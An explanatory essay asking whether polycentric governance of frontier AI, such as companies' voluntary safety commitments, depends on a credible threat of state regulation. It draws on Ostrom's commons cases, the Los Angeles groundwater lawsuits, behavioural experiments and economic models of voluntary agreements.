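# Does polycentric AI governance depend on a background threat of state regulation?

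## What are polycentric governance and the shadow of hierarchy?

Polycentric governance is the order that arises when several formally independent decision centres adjust to each other without any single body in charge. Scholars of American city government took up the idea around 1960, and later researchers applied it to policing, irrigation, fisheries and forests. The shadow of hierarchy comes from separate research on how governments deal with companies and other organised interests. Hierarchy here means a state's capacity to make and enforce binding rules without the consent of those bound. Its shadow is the way voluntary conduct changes when the state is credibly expected to impose rules if that conduct falls short. For example, a trade association acts in the shadow of hierarchy when it polices its own members because it expects a law if it doesn't.

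The many independent centres in polycentric governance may behave well only because a state could step in, even though the arrangement looks like an alternative to control from above. This matters in practice for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because the companies that build them have made many of their safety promises voluntarily. Some people who fear dangerous AI want one authority to control it, and a common reply is that many centres can manage the danger between them. That reply may be weaker than it looks if the centres depend on the threat of state intervention.

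### Many centres and no one in charge

The standard definition comes from Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), who wrote that "polycentric" connotes "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other" (reprinted in Vincent Ostrom's *The Meaning of American Federalism*, 1991). They were describing American metropolitan areas, each governed by many cities, counties and special districts. Reformers called this arrangement "organized chaos" and wanted to merge it into one metropolitan government. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied that it might already be a working system.

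Formally independent centres form a system only to the extent that they take each other into account, so fifty towns that ignore one another are not a polycentric order. The essay says centres might take each other into account by competing, by signing contracts and cooperating, or by taking disputes to a body that settles them. Whether they do any of this has to be checked case by case.

Police patrols in Los Angeles County are an everyday example of polycentric governance. After Lakewood incorporated as a city in 1954, the county expanded its business of selling municipal services to small cities. It sold policing by the unit, with each unit providing one car on continuous patrol and supporting services at a stated price. A city could run its own force or sign a contract with the county on those terms. Private firms competed for other work, such as street sweeping. Under a single metropolitan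 authority, one department would set the level of patrol for every suburb, and residents who wanted more would have to persuade the government of the whole region. Under anarchy, nothing would hold the county to its contract if it stopped sending the car.

Reformers objected that so many departments must waste effort duplicating each other's work. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom (2009) described how she and her colleagues tested this in 80 metropolitan areas in the 1970s. They found that two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. The most efficient departments also got more out of given inputs in areas with many departments than in areas with few. For radio communication and crime laboratories, however, areas did better with a small number of producers. These findings refute the charge of chaos, at least for policing, but they don't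 explain what holds such an arrangement together. Policing is also a fairly easy case, since much of the benefit of a patrol stays inside the city that pays for it.

Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren observed that when towns share a nuisance such as smog, no town has much incentive to bear the full cost of curbing it, and each excuses its own inaction by pointing to everyone else's. This is free-riding, which means enjoying the benefit of others' restraint without sharing its cost. They added that someone may need the power to impose sanctions where costs and benefits fall unevenly.

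The founding text already described two roles for the state. Water suppliers in southern California who pumped from the same underground basins took their disputes to the state courts, whose rulings came to supply many of the region's basic water policies. Local officials also put a good deal of effort into negotiating with each other, partly to keep decisions out of the hands of the state legislature. The founding text considered this effort justified if it could "prevent the loss of local autonomy to higher levels of government". This threat of losing decisions to the legislature is an example of the shadow of hierarchy, though the text doesn't use that term and the threat applied to public bodies rather than firms.

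The definition differs between versions on this point. Elinor Ostrom quoted the 1961 text as using "central mechanisms" for the bodies that resolve conflicts, but the 1991 reprint has "mediating mechanisms". The wording matters because a mediator need not have any power over the parties.

In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) conceded that the original essay had seriously neglected the general rules within which the centres act. Laws do not enforce themselves, he wrote, so any lasting social order needs some people who can apply sanctions to others. A polycentric order is distinctive because no single office holds the final monopoly of legitimate force. Many officials each have limited power to make, enforce or change legal relations, and each can block the others. To perform well, he added, such an order needs units whose size matches the reach of the problem, joint ventures where these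 benefit all parties, and ways to resolve conflicts between units. On this account, an arrangement can depend heavily on public enforcement without depending on one supreme enforcer. Thomas Hobbes, by contrast, held that law needed a sovereign above it.

### The threat in the background

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf established the shadow of hierarchy as a concept in governance research. In *Games Real Actors Could Play*, Scharpf (1994) observed that the modern world shows more coordination than community, market and hierarchy can plausibly explain. He sought the rest of the explanation in negotiations within an existing structure, whether a hierarchical organisation or a network of cooperating parties. Kazama, a Japanese scholar of public policy, credits him with presenting the shadow of hierarchy as the condition under which self-adjusting negotiation works.

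In *How Much Statehood Does it Take*, the political scientist Tanja Börzel (2012) gives a definition that fits companies. State actors cast a shadow of hierarchy when they credibly threaten to adopt and enforce binding rules on their own if private actors are not willing to take part in governing. The threat has to depend on what companies do, because they have no reason for restraint if the law will come regardless or will never come.

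Börzel also explained how the threat works. Self-regulation takes time and money, and companies have no institutional duty to serve the public, so they often decline to do it when left alone. If they expect a rule to be imposed otherwise, a voluntary agreement somewhat closer to the common good may burden them less than legislation would. Once an agreement exists, each signatory has a reason to leave the work of upholding it to the others, and business associations rarely have penalties strong enough to stop this. The threat of intervention makes backing out less attractive. Officials who review the agreement can also make it harder for companies to settle on terms that suit only themselves.

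From this Börzel concluded that self-coordination hardly ever occurs unless state actors with the power to decide unilaterally are in some way involved. She softened this claim in the same paper with cases from countries with weak states, where damage to a brand or the laws of a company's home country partly substituted for the state's threat. She also did not think that more state power always helps. A "medium" shadow, as she called it, requires a state strong enough to make its threat believable and to resist capture by industry, but not so strong that it has no reason to seek cooperation. By her account, Scharpf thought hierarchy was superior in principle because it can settle conflicts over who gets what, but he also showed that the conditions for it to work well seldom fully hold.

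The strength of the shadow depends on what companies expect. Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, count both legislation and executive decisions as hierarchy. In their account, companies weigh how likely legislators are to carry out a threat to legislate, and in what form. A regulatory threat is a statement or step by officials which signals that binding rules will follow unless conduct changes. It can therefore lose its force well before anyone withdraws it, for example if an election leaves a bill without a majority.

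### The arrangement around frontier AI

Companies, industry bodies and governments all set rules or make commitments on frontier AI. Leading developers publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They also work together through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and have signed pledges at international summits, including Seoul in 2024. National institutes, beginning with Britain's, test some models before release. Some American states, including California, have passed their own laws. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) reports that US national policy up to 2025 relied mainly on existing regulators and voluntary standards; Clark was writing from Anthropic, one of the developers concerned. The European Union passed a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024. It requires developers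 of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, test them adversarially, reduce the risks and track serious incidents. It presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A code of practice followed in 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the first to sign it.

On paper, this easily passes the 1961 test of formal independence. It is less clear whether the parts adjust to each other well enough to count as a system, and some of the centres are states. Voluntary and compulsory rules can also be hard to tell apart. No law obliges a company to sign the European code, but Hadfield and Clark point out that following it gives a company a presumption of compliance with an Act that does bind it. The code is therefore a poor example of a voluntary commitment in the strict sense, a public promise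 that no law requires a company to make or keep. Strictly voluntary commitments still matter a great deal. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six governance arrangements and described the developers' own commitments as the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems. States plainly take part in governing AI, so the dispute is over whether the voluntary part would exist, and last, if nobody expected a state to compel it.

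### What "depends" could mean

The word covers at least three claims, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others.

Dependence at adoption is the claim that a company would not have made a commitment without a regulatory threat. Timing alone can't establish this. If a company makes a pledge a month after a minister's warning, the warning may have caused the pledge, or the same alarming event may have caused both. The claim would be weaker if a company that faced no serious prospect of law made the same kind of commitment, or if there were good evidence that a company had settled on its policy for its own reasons before officials raised the subject. Commitments that require little change are weak evidence either way, because a company needs no threat to promise what it was going to do anyway.

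Dependence in upkeep is the claim that a company would keep a commitment it has made only under a continuing threat. The claim can be tested when the threat recedes. If a company still pays for its safety tests and holds back a model that fails them, even though no legislature is likely to act and a rival is ready to take its customers, that would be hard to reconcile with the claim. If companies instead loosen their promises soon after the threat fades, that supports the claim, though perhaps less than it first appears. A company may drop a test because the test turned out to be useless, or because a competitor pulled ahead. The threat may also have faded in Washington but not in Brussels, where the same company wants to sell.

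Adopting a safety commitment may take more or less of a threat than keeping it. Companies may need a push to hire a safety team and build a testing procedure, which then take little effort to maintain. Or a company may promise freely when it has nothing to give up, and be tempted to break the promise only years later, when it has a valuable model that it can't release under its own policy. Héritier and Lehmkuhl summarise research on the European paper and PVC industries, where a threat of legislation prompted the industries to regulate themselves. Keeping their promises still required at least a weak shadow of hierarchy, and monitoring by campaign groups was not enough. Two industries are weak evidence for a general rule, but if the pattern is general, keeping a commitment takes less of a threat than adopting it, though still some.

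The remaining, broader claim is that voluntary arrangements may depend on other things that states supply, such as courts, enforcement of contracts, information and basic security. Börzel insisted that statehood involves more than the threat of regulation. States also lend legitimacy, and a government without money, staff or knowledge is an unreliable partner even in a voluntary scheme. This could apply to AI. An outside tester who examines an unreleased model will normally want a contract that a court would enforce, and a government may know things about weapons that a software company does not.

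An arrangement that settles disputes and enforces its members' agreements where state courts are unavailable or unused would count against this claim. Vincent Ostrom thought such arrangements were common, and pointed to private arbitration among traders, in professional societies and in organised crime, where members can't realistically sue one another. Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared fisheries and irrigation systems are also relevant, although her list of features that long-lived systems tend to share includes a government that recognises the users' right to make their own rules.

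The claim that polycentric governance depends on courts and contracts is probably the easiest of these to establish and the least damaging to the case for such governance. Almost every business in a rich country relies on both, and an order that needs courts is still polycentric by Vincent Ostrom's definition as long as no single office has final authority over everything. Proof that AI developers rely on contract law therefore would not show that they restrain themselves only under threat.

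## Did Ostrom's successful commons work without the state?

The best-known evidence that people can restrain themselves without being ordered to comes from shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. Economists call these common-pool resources, meaning that whatever one person takes is gone for the others and that it is hard to keep people out. The usual prediction is that users will ruin such a resource unless a government controls it or somebody owns it. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) gathers cases in which users sustained the resource without either, in some places for centuries.

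The state played a role in those cases more often than the book's reputation suggests. Mansbridge (2014), in *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons*, argued that complex resource problems often need action by higher levels of the state, starting with a threat to impose a solution if the users can't agree on one. This holds for the groundwater basins of southern California, and if it held for all of Ostrom's successes, they would support the shadow-of-hierarchy argument instead of refuting it. But in her Swiss, Spanish and Turkish cases, the state mostly recognised the local arrangement or left it alone, and she reports no threat that would explain why users limited what they took.

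### What the design principles ask of the state

Ostrom found that the long-lived systems had very different rules but shared certain features, which she called design principles. In these systems, it is clear who may use the resource. The rules suit local conditions, and most people bound by them can help change them. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence, and there is a cheap way to settle disputes. Besides these six principles, she listed two about how the users relate to larger bodies. She called the whole list speculative and did not claim that a system must have every feature to last.

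The seventh principle, the right to organise, is that governments do not challenge users' right to devise their own institutions. Fishers can often enforce their own rules about who fishes where, as long as officials give those rules at least minimal recognition. If officials insist that only they can make rules, a fisher who dislikes a local rule can ask them to overturn it. The principle therefore requires the state to show restraint, but not to threaten anyone.

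The eighth principle, nested enterprises, applies to resources that are part of a larger system. Users organise monitoring, enforcement and other governance tasks in several layers, because farmers on a small side canal face different problems from those who share the main works on the river. Mansbridge takes nesting to mean that local groups often have to operate within state structures, which can supply coercion and other resources. That fits some of Ostrom's cases but not all. In the Philippines, nine irrigation societies formed their own federation to maintain a dam that the river destroyed every year, sometimes three or four times. Members owed an average of 39 days' unpaid work in 1980 and turned up for about 94% of it. The societies fined absentees themselves. They did register the federation as a corporation in 1978 to get a secure legal title from the state, because a new national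 code granted water rights only to individuals and legal persons.

### Törbel, the Spanish canals and Alanya

In Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, farmers own their fields privately but share the high summer pastures. Residents signed articles in 1483 that set up an association to regulate the pastures, forests and waste land. A rule from 1517 bars anyone from sending more cows up the mountain than he can feed through the winter. A local official fines those who break it and keeps half the money. Cheating is easy to spot because someone already counts the cows at the start of the summer to work out each family's share of the cheese.

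The village, the canton and the Swiss federation accept organisations like Törbel's as legitimate, but the users make all the major decisions about the pasture. Anthony and Campbell (2011), in *States, social capital and cooperation*, nevertheless detect "an echo of the state" and suggest that the villagers may have modelled their grazing shares on Swiss proportional representation. This is unlikely, because the grazing rule is three centuries older than the modern federal state. A better reason for caution about saying that Törbel worked without the state is that the village is itself a public authority. Törbel managed without a threat from higher levels of government, but a farmer who voted against a village rule still had to obey it or pay the fine.

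Irrigators in eastern Spain faced much greater temptation, since stealing water in a dry season could save a farmer's whole crop. In 1435, 84 irrigators met in a monastery in Valencia to approve rules for two canals that were already old. The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, called a syndic, who employs guards. The syndics of seven canals sit as a water court every Thursday outside the cathedral, where they hear disputes without lawyers and decide on the spot. When water is short, as it usually is, it passes from farm to farm in a fixed order, so the next farmer has good reason to stand nearby and watch the one before him.

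Castellón had a very similar system, and its surviving books of fines record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Most fines were a few pennies. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally. The books record about 200 illegal takings, less than 1% of those opportunities. The guards must have missed some thefts, but the rate would be low even if the true number were several times higher.

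The state's role differed from one Spanish town to another. The state tolerated the irrigators of Valencia, whose independence was well established before a centralised monarchy came to dominate Spain. In Murcia the city gave some help through its mayor, who chairs the water court but votes only to break a tie. In Alicante the crown took over the irrigators' dam in 1739 and kept it until 1840, and the farmers regained the right to choose their own officials only 25 years after that. Ostrom treats a big dam as something that a ruler in search of revenue can seize. She gives no sign that the crown would have stayed away if the farmers had shared their water better, so this was not a conditional threat that rewarded restraint.

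The fishery at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, is much younger. By the early 1970s its roughly 100 fishers were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently, and the competition was driving up their costs. Members of the local co-operative spent more than a decade working out an alternative by trial and error. Each September all licensed fishers draw lots for named fishing spots. They then move one spot east every day until January and one spot west every day until May, so everybody gets a turn at the good ones. A fisher with a good spot arrives early, notices any intruder and defends the spot by force if he has to.

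At Alanya the state recognised the fishers' arrangement and helped a little. National law gave co-operatives jurisdiction over "local arrangements", and each year the fishers deposit their signed list with the mayor and the local gendarmes. The fishers do the policing themselves. Alanya is a success, but a less proven one than Törbel. Ostrom classed it as fragile because nothing limits the number of fishers who can join and there is no regular forum for changing the rules.

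These three cases are better evidence about how users keep rules than about how they adopt them. Ostrom admitted that nobody can reconstruct who first proposed the Swiss or Spanish rules, or who opposed them. A lord or a king may have pressured the users, and the surviving records would not show it. The origins of Alanya's system are known. The fishers there acted because of violence and rising costs, with no sign of pressure from officials. Alanya is therefore evidence that users can adopt rules without a threat from the state, but the question remains open for Törbel and Valencia.

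There is better evidence that people can maintain a commons' rules without depending on the state. Ostrom found that in her long-lived cases, no outside authority was present enough to play any role in day-to-day enforcement. These cases show that people can maintain demanding rules for centuries without state supervision. But she picked them because they had lasted, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

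Ostrom explained the upkeep with an idea that the political scientist Margaret Levi had applied to taxpayers. Most people pay willingly as long as they believe that others are paying too, and they believe this partly because somebody punishes cheats. Levi mainly had a ruler in mind as the enforcer, but Ostrom's users enforced the rules themselves. Each user in effect promises to follow the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as most of the others do. Watching the neighbours then has a private benefit, because it shows each user whether it is still safe to comply. In this account, coercion is essential but doesn't have to come from a state. People who argue for the shadow of hierarchy sometimes conclude that a state is necessary merely because coercion is.

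### How a lawsuit ended the pumping race in California

The groundwater under Los Angeles County is the case where the state did threaten to intervene. If people pump more water from an underground basin than is naturally replaced (the "safe yield"), the sand and gravel eventually compact and hold less water. Near the coast, seawater also gets in. By the 1940s, both the inland Raymond Basin and the coastal West Basin were being overpumped.

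California law encouraged people to pump too much groundwater. Landowners who pumped it for use on their own land had equal claims in a shortage. Those who pumped it for use elsewhere, such as water companies, ranked by seniority and came behind the landowners. But anyone who openly took water for more than five years when there was no surplus could gain a right superior to both. A landowner who waited too long to sue might lose his right, but if he sued too early, a court might find that there was still a surplus. Nobody knew how much water there was or how much the others were taking. Lawyers told their clients to pump what they needed and defend it later.

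In the Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped about as much water as the other 30 producers combined. During the 1930s it tried and failed to negotiate a voluntary cut with them, and in 1937 it sued them. The same parties therefore bargained over the same water problem both without a court and with one. This is about as close as Ostrom's cases come to testing whether users depended on the state to adopt shared rules.

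The court first asked a state agency, the Division of Water Resources, to study the basin. The agency finished a draft report in 1943, at a cost of about $53,000, which gave all the parties the same figures. It estimated pumping at 29,400 acre-feet a year and the safe yield at 21,900. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.)

The lawsuit also changed what would happen if the pumpers failed to agree. Previously the race would have continued, but now a judge would decide who lost water, and nobody could predict how. Ostrom illustrated the bargaining with rounded numbers. Suppose the landowners take 12,000 acre-feet and the other pumpers 18,000, and the total has to fall from 30,000 to about 22,000. If the judge gives the other pumpers priority, the landowners are left with 4,000. If he gives the landowners priority, the others are left with 10,000. If both sides agree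 to the same proportional cut, the landowners get about 8,800 and the others about 13,100. Each side then does much better than its worst case, and nobody has to pay for a long trial.

Within six months, 30 of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to cut pumping proportionately, and one more signed later. One lawyer represented 16 of the parties, which helped. In December 1944 the judge adopted their deal instead of writing his own and made it binding on everyone, including the last holdout, which appealed and lost. He made the Division the "watermaster", an official monitor that records how much each party pumps. The parties paid two-thirds of the cost and the state paid the rest.

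Agreement was harder to reach in the West Basin, where the lawsuit, begun in 1945, involved about 500 parties, none of them dominant. In 1952 the state's expert recommended cutting pumping from 90,000 acre-feet to 30,000, which appalled even supporters of a cut. A committee of lawyers and engineers from the local water association used the prospect of such a large cut to bargain for a reduction of 25% to 30%. Signers didn't have to cut pumping until holders of 80% of the rights had signed and the court had approved the agreement, so nobody risked cutting back alone. By November 1954, holders of 82.5% of the rights had signed.

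The city of Hawthorne refused to sign the agreement and kept increasing its pumping. By 1960 it was taking over 2,250 acre-feet a year more than its share under the agreement, which lowered the water under its neighbours. They sent envoys and gave Hawthorne's mayor a seat on their executive committee, but neither worked. The final judgment in 1961 ordered Hawthorne to cut back, and the city complied after appealing and losing. This is the clearest example of hierarchy in the strict sense in these cases, because Hawthorne never consented and obeyed because a court could make it.

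Keeping the agreements going took much less force. The watermaster tried to stay neutral and left it to the parties to sue one another, but every year it published how much each of them had pumped. When the Moneta Water Company took more than its share for a couple of years, the watermaster spent several pages of its annual report on it, and the company soon complied. Newcomers who pumped without buying rights did face lawsuits. For the original parties other than Hawthorne, publicity was nearly always enough, but they all knew that any one of them could go back to court.

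### Threats and other kinds of help

Mansbridge identified four roles a state can play when many groups manage a resource together. It can threaten to impose a solution if they do not agree. It can supply fairly neutral information, since people tend to believe the facts that suit them. It can provide a setting in which they can reach enforceable agreements cheaply. It can also help to monitor compliance and punish violations. The state played all four roles in California, where a judge could impose a ruling, geological surveys supplied information, court proceedings provided a setting for agreements, and the watermaster helped to monitor and enforce them.

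In Törbel, Valencia and Alanya, the users gathered the facts, held the meetings and did the monitoring themselves. Mansbridge is right that all four roles appear in Ostrom's book, but that doesn't show that a state threat is typical of Ostrom's successes. Mansbridge's claim was about complex problems, and California's was complex because hundreds of parties with conflicting legal rights were pumping groundwater they couldn't see. Ostrom largely agreed about this case. She strongly doubted that the pumpers could have designed their institutions without the help of public geologists, or that they would have succeeded under an indifferent government.

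Anthony and Campbell complain that the state appears often in Ostrom's descriptions but hardly at all in her theory. The theory of the state she used treats rulers mainly as predators in search of revenue. They quote her own remark that the Raymond Basin parties negotiated "in the shadow of the court", and add that states also provide money and legitimacy. When American chipmakers wanted a joint research consortium in the 1980s, at an estimated cost of $1 billion, the Department of Defense paid half, and the government exempted the consortium from antitrust law. These additions strengthen the case that co-operation often depends on the state, but do little to show that it depends on a threat, because a subsidy and an exemption are both favours.

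Ashutosh Sarker and William Blomquist made a similar correction in their 2019 article *Addressing Misperceptions of Governing the Commons*. They objected to reading Ostrom's book as an argument for communities that need nothing from the state. That reading is hard to reconcile with the history of the California basins, which Blomquist had studied as Ostrom's doctoral student.

However, a court in the background was not enough to produce agreement. In the Mojave Desert, a public water agency started a lawsuit in 1966 to settle rights over a vast region with 15 different basins. The agency had the same state law behind it as the coastal cases and hired a lawyer who had worked on them. But it treated the region as a single basin and dealt mainly with the big pumpers. A state report had denied that two of the largest areas were short of water. The threat of a court ruling gave people a reason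 to bargain, but they had no shared view of the problem and no voluntary association in which to argue out the facts. After several recall elections, the lawsuit came to a halt in 1974 with nothing settled.

### When outside control displaces self-restraint

States also undermined arrangements that had been working. When Nepal nationalised its forests, villagers who had limited their own cutting began to overexploit them, reportedly because they felt the forests were no longer theirs. The government reversed the policy in 1978, with encouraging results. Near Bodrum, in Turkey, the government encouraged fishers to build big trawlers and rarely enforced the three-mile limit that protected the small boats. Anthony and Campbell blame failures like this on the state's unwillingness to enforce local agreements. But Ostrom wrote that no single cause explained the failure of Bodrum and a second Turkish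 fishery, which both had many fishers with different equipment and conflicting interests.

Experiments can separate these influences better than history can. In 1992 Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner published *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, whose title alludes to Thomas Hobbes's remark that promises without a sword are only words. Groups of eight students repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource whose rate of return fell as the group invested more in it. In the version with the strongest temptation to overuse the resource, groups that could not talk earned 21% of the maximum possible return from it. Letting them talk once raised this to 55%, and letting them talk repeatedly raised it to 73%, although nothing enforced their agreements.

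The researchers then let players pay to fine one another. Without any discussion, this brought earnings to only 37%, or 9% after subtracting fines and fees. Groups that talked once and chose to adopt a system of fines earned 93%, or 90% after these costs. Fines were therefore very effective when players had agreed to use them, but close to useless when the experimenters simply made them available. No outside authority punished anyone in any of these versions, but the experimenters recorded every choice accurately and collected every fine. Users of a real commons have to organise this themselves or get it from a state.

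*Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, published in 2000 by Juan Camilo Cárdenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis, added an outside regulator to an experimental game played by villagers in rural Colombia. In groups of eight, the villagers chose how many months to spend gathering firewood from a forest, knowing that heavy gathering would damage everyone's water supply. The group earned the most if each player spent one month. Purely selfish players would each spend six months and earn about a quarter as much.

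After some rounds without talk or rules, some groups could discuss the problem between rounds. Others faced a rule that limited each person to one month of gathering, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection in each round and a fine for exceeding the limit. Standard theory predicted that even this weak rule would help somewhat. Gathering fell at first but soon crept back up, and the groups that talked did better. The villagers under the rule also began to choose more selfishly than they had before. The rule seems to have led them to consider whether cheating was worth the risk instead of what was fair to the group.

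This is good evidence against weak regulation imposed from outside, and it fits what happened in Nepal's forests. It is weaker evidence against the shadow of hierarchy, because the villagers got the rule whatever they did. To test the effect of a conditional threat, the experimenters would have had to announce that the rule would arrive only if the villagers kept gathering too much. The pumpers in the Raymond Basin were in a position closer to that.

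### How a handful of AI companies differs from a village

According to Ostrom, users are most likely to agree on better rules when most of them believe they will be harmed without new rules, the proposed rules would affect them in similar ways, and they care about the long run. Agreement is also more likely when information is easy to get, rules are easy to enforce, people trust one another, and the group is fairly small and stable. Few companies are at the frontier of AI, but Ostrom thought the number of people mattered less than the other conditions, which look much less favourable in AI.

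The biggest difference between Ostrom's commons and AI is who gets hurt. Ostrom deliberately confined her study to cases in which users mainly harm one another, and left out one-sided pollution and groups that could act as a cartel. Farmers who overgraze a meadow have less grass for their own cows, so they need less outside pressure than AI companies do. A dangerous AI model could injure many people who have no say in what the companies agree. The companies might follow their agreement perfectly even if its rules are far too lax to protect everyone else.

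Public trust is a little like a pasture that AI companies share. Anthony and Campbell count public confidence in markets as a collective good, and point to the banks that stopped trusting and lending to one another in 2008. One AI company's accident could likewise leave its rivals with fewer customers and less freedom. The companies therefore have some reason to police each other, but only against harms that the public would notice and blame on the industry.

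Monitoring would also be much harder. An irrigator can see whether his neighbour's gate is open, and California's pumpers had meters, but an AI company can't see what its rival is training or which safety tests it has skipped. AI companies may also have less time to benefit from restraint. Törbel's farmers expected their grandchildren to graze the same meadows. An AI company that expects a competitor to overtake it within months is more like a pumper before the lawsuit, who knew that somebody else would take any water he left in the ground.

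Ostrom's systems could also survive mistakes. Alanya took a decade to get its rules right, Castellón fined water thieves only a few pennies, and the West Basin withstood years of overpumping by Hawthorne. Small penalties after the event work when damage is slow and repairable. Villagers took stronger precautions when one breach could ruin everybody. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, the temptation to break the dikes was so great that all the adult men patrolled them together every night until the drought ended. The equivalent for AI would be something like constant mutual inspection, which rivals with trade secrets have strong reasons to refuse.

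An agreement among competitors to hold back a product may also look like a cartel, so AI companies could need the state's permission to make the kind of bargain that the fishers of Alanya made by themselves. The pumpers around Los Angeles had a court that could bind all of them, including Hawthorne, but no court has that power over AI companies in different countries.

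## How does a threat of regulation make companies restrain themselves?

The pumpers of the Raymond Basin accepted a cut because a judge might otherwise have imposed a worse one. Since the 1990s, economists have modelled similar bargains between companies and governments, usually ones in which the harm is pollution and the threatened law would limit or tax it. Much of the later work is about how such bargains can fail, in some cases even while officials are still threatening to act.

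### Paying to avoid a law

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, begin with one polluter and one regulator. The company can sign a voluntary agreement to cut its pollution, or it can refuse and risk a law that forces it to. It signs if the agreement costs no more than the expected cost of the law, which is the cost of complying multiplied by the chance that the law passes. They show that with one company, some agreement always leaves both sides better off. The likelier the law, the larger the cut the company will generally accept. If the law is likely enough, the cut may, but need not, reach the level that is best for society.

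Suppose that cutting q units of pollution costs a company q², because each unit is harder to remove than the last, and that a proposed law would require a cut of ten units, at a cost of 100. If the law has an even chance of passing, refusing a deal costs the company 50 on average, so it will agree to cut up to seven units, which costs 49. The regulator can expect a cut of only five units on average without a deal, so both sides prefer a deal at six. If the law's chance of passing drops to one in four, the company will agree to cut at most five units.

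Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, give two reasons why regulators and companies make voluntary agreements. An agreement replaces an uncertain outcome with a certain one, and it saves the regulator the effort of getting a law passed. They count as restraint only what a company does beyond the measures that already pay for themselves, for example by pleasing customers, staff or investors. An AI company that tests a model for errors because errors would drive customers away is not restraining itself in this sense.

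### When campaigners have to organise first

Passing a law often takes a campaign, and campaigns are expensive. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a three-stage game. Companies first choose how much to cut their pollution. Citizens then decide whether to pay to organise for a law. If they do, they and the companies lobby against each other over how strict it should be. Companies can therefore prevent the law by cutting pollution just enough that citizens would gain too little from it to justify a campaign. Both sides can be better off, because neither pays for a political fight.

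The three economists tested this with data on toxic chemical releases in American states from 1988 to 1992. They measured the threat by membership of conservation groups, since existing members are easier to mobilise. Releases fell faster in states with more members, as the model predicts. However, those states probably also had more customers, workers and neighbours who objected to pollution, and companies may have been responding directly to them rather than to the chance of a law.

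*Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2007) came closer to isolating the effect of the threat. New Source Review, an American programme, sets strict emission limits for older power plants whose owners have significantly modified them. In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency sued the owners of 46 plants for violations. Keohane and his colleagues estimated how likely each plant was to be named in a lawsuit, given its past emissions and investments. A one-standard-deviation increase in that probability was associated with a fall of about 10% in a plant's emissions on the eve of the lawsuits. This is good evidence that companies respond to threats before anyone carries them out. But these companies feared the enforcement of an existing law, which is a more credible threat than a law that nobody has written yet.

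A stronger threat doesn't always produce more restraint. In *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (2004), Lyon and Maxwell considered an industry that can forestall a green group's campaign by restraining itself, but doesn't know whether the campaign would succeed. Suppose, in their equations, that campaigning costs the group 4% of what it would gain from the law. If the bill would have a 5% chance of passing, the industry can deter the campaign by making a fifth of the cut that the law would require, which is worth the cost. If the bill would have a 50% chance, the industry would have to make 92% of the cut, so it does nothing and takes the chance that the bill will fail. At 95%, it would have to make about 96% of the cut, and it does so because the law would otherwise be almost certain to pass.

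Lyon and Maxwell also found that companies may restrain themselves more when they are unsure how much a campaign would cost their opponents. They offered this as a possible reason why some American companies were cutting greenhouse gases in 2004, even though the Bush administration flatly rejected mandatory limits. If they are right, the shadow-of-hierarchy argument is harder to test, because restraint under a faint threat is not necessarily evidence against it. But this reasoning could attribute too much restraint to the threat of regulation. Lyon and Maxwell had noted in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) that companies sign agreements without any strong threat, so forestalling regulation can't be their only motive.

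### What the threat has to depend on

The following illustration, again with invented numbers, shows when a company keeps a promise it has already made. Keeping the promise costs c. A mandate, meaning a binding law, would cost the company a further L. The chance of a mandate is p0 if the company breaks its promise and p1 if it keeps it. The company may also get private benefits b from keeping it, such as the trust of customers. If it keeps the promise, it expects to pay c + p1L − b. If it breaks the promise, it expects to pay p0L. It therefore keeps the promise if

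c ≤ (p0 − p1)L + b

The company's reward depends on how much its conduct changes the chance of a mandate, however high or low that chance is. In the table, keeping the promise always costs 30 and the mandate would cost 100.

| Situation | Calculation | Value of keeping the promise | Does the company keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong conditional threat | (0.5 − 0.1) × 100 | 40 | Yes |
| Threat has faded | (0.15 − 0.1) × 100 | 5 | No |
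| Faded threat, private benefits of 25 | 5 + 25 | 30 | Yes, just |
| Faded threat, second jurisdiction also threatens | 5 + (0.5 − 0.1) × 80 | 37 | Yes |
| Mandate certain either way | (1 − 1) × 100 | 0 | No |
| No prospect of a mandate | (0 − 0) × 100 | 0 | No |

The second jurisdiction in the table is a foreign government whose mandate would cost the company an extra 80. This government can restore the incentive, but only if the same promise satisfies both governments and the foreign one has not yet decided whether to impose its mandate. A foreign law that is already in force may make the company behave well in that market, but it doesn't reward the company for keeping a voluntary promise elsewhere.

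The last two rows quantify Börzel's point that a threat has to depend on what companies do. The zero for a certain mandate is consistent with Segerson and Miceli's finding that a likelier law produces more restraint, because in their model an agreement prevents the law, so a higher probability only gives companies more to lose by refusing. Fleckinger and Glachant similarly argue that a regulator has to negotiate first and legislate only if the talks fail, because companies have no reason to bargain over a law that has already passed. A company may still prepare early for a law it knows is coming, since a rushed change can cost more, but then it is complying in advance.

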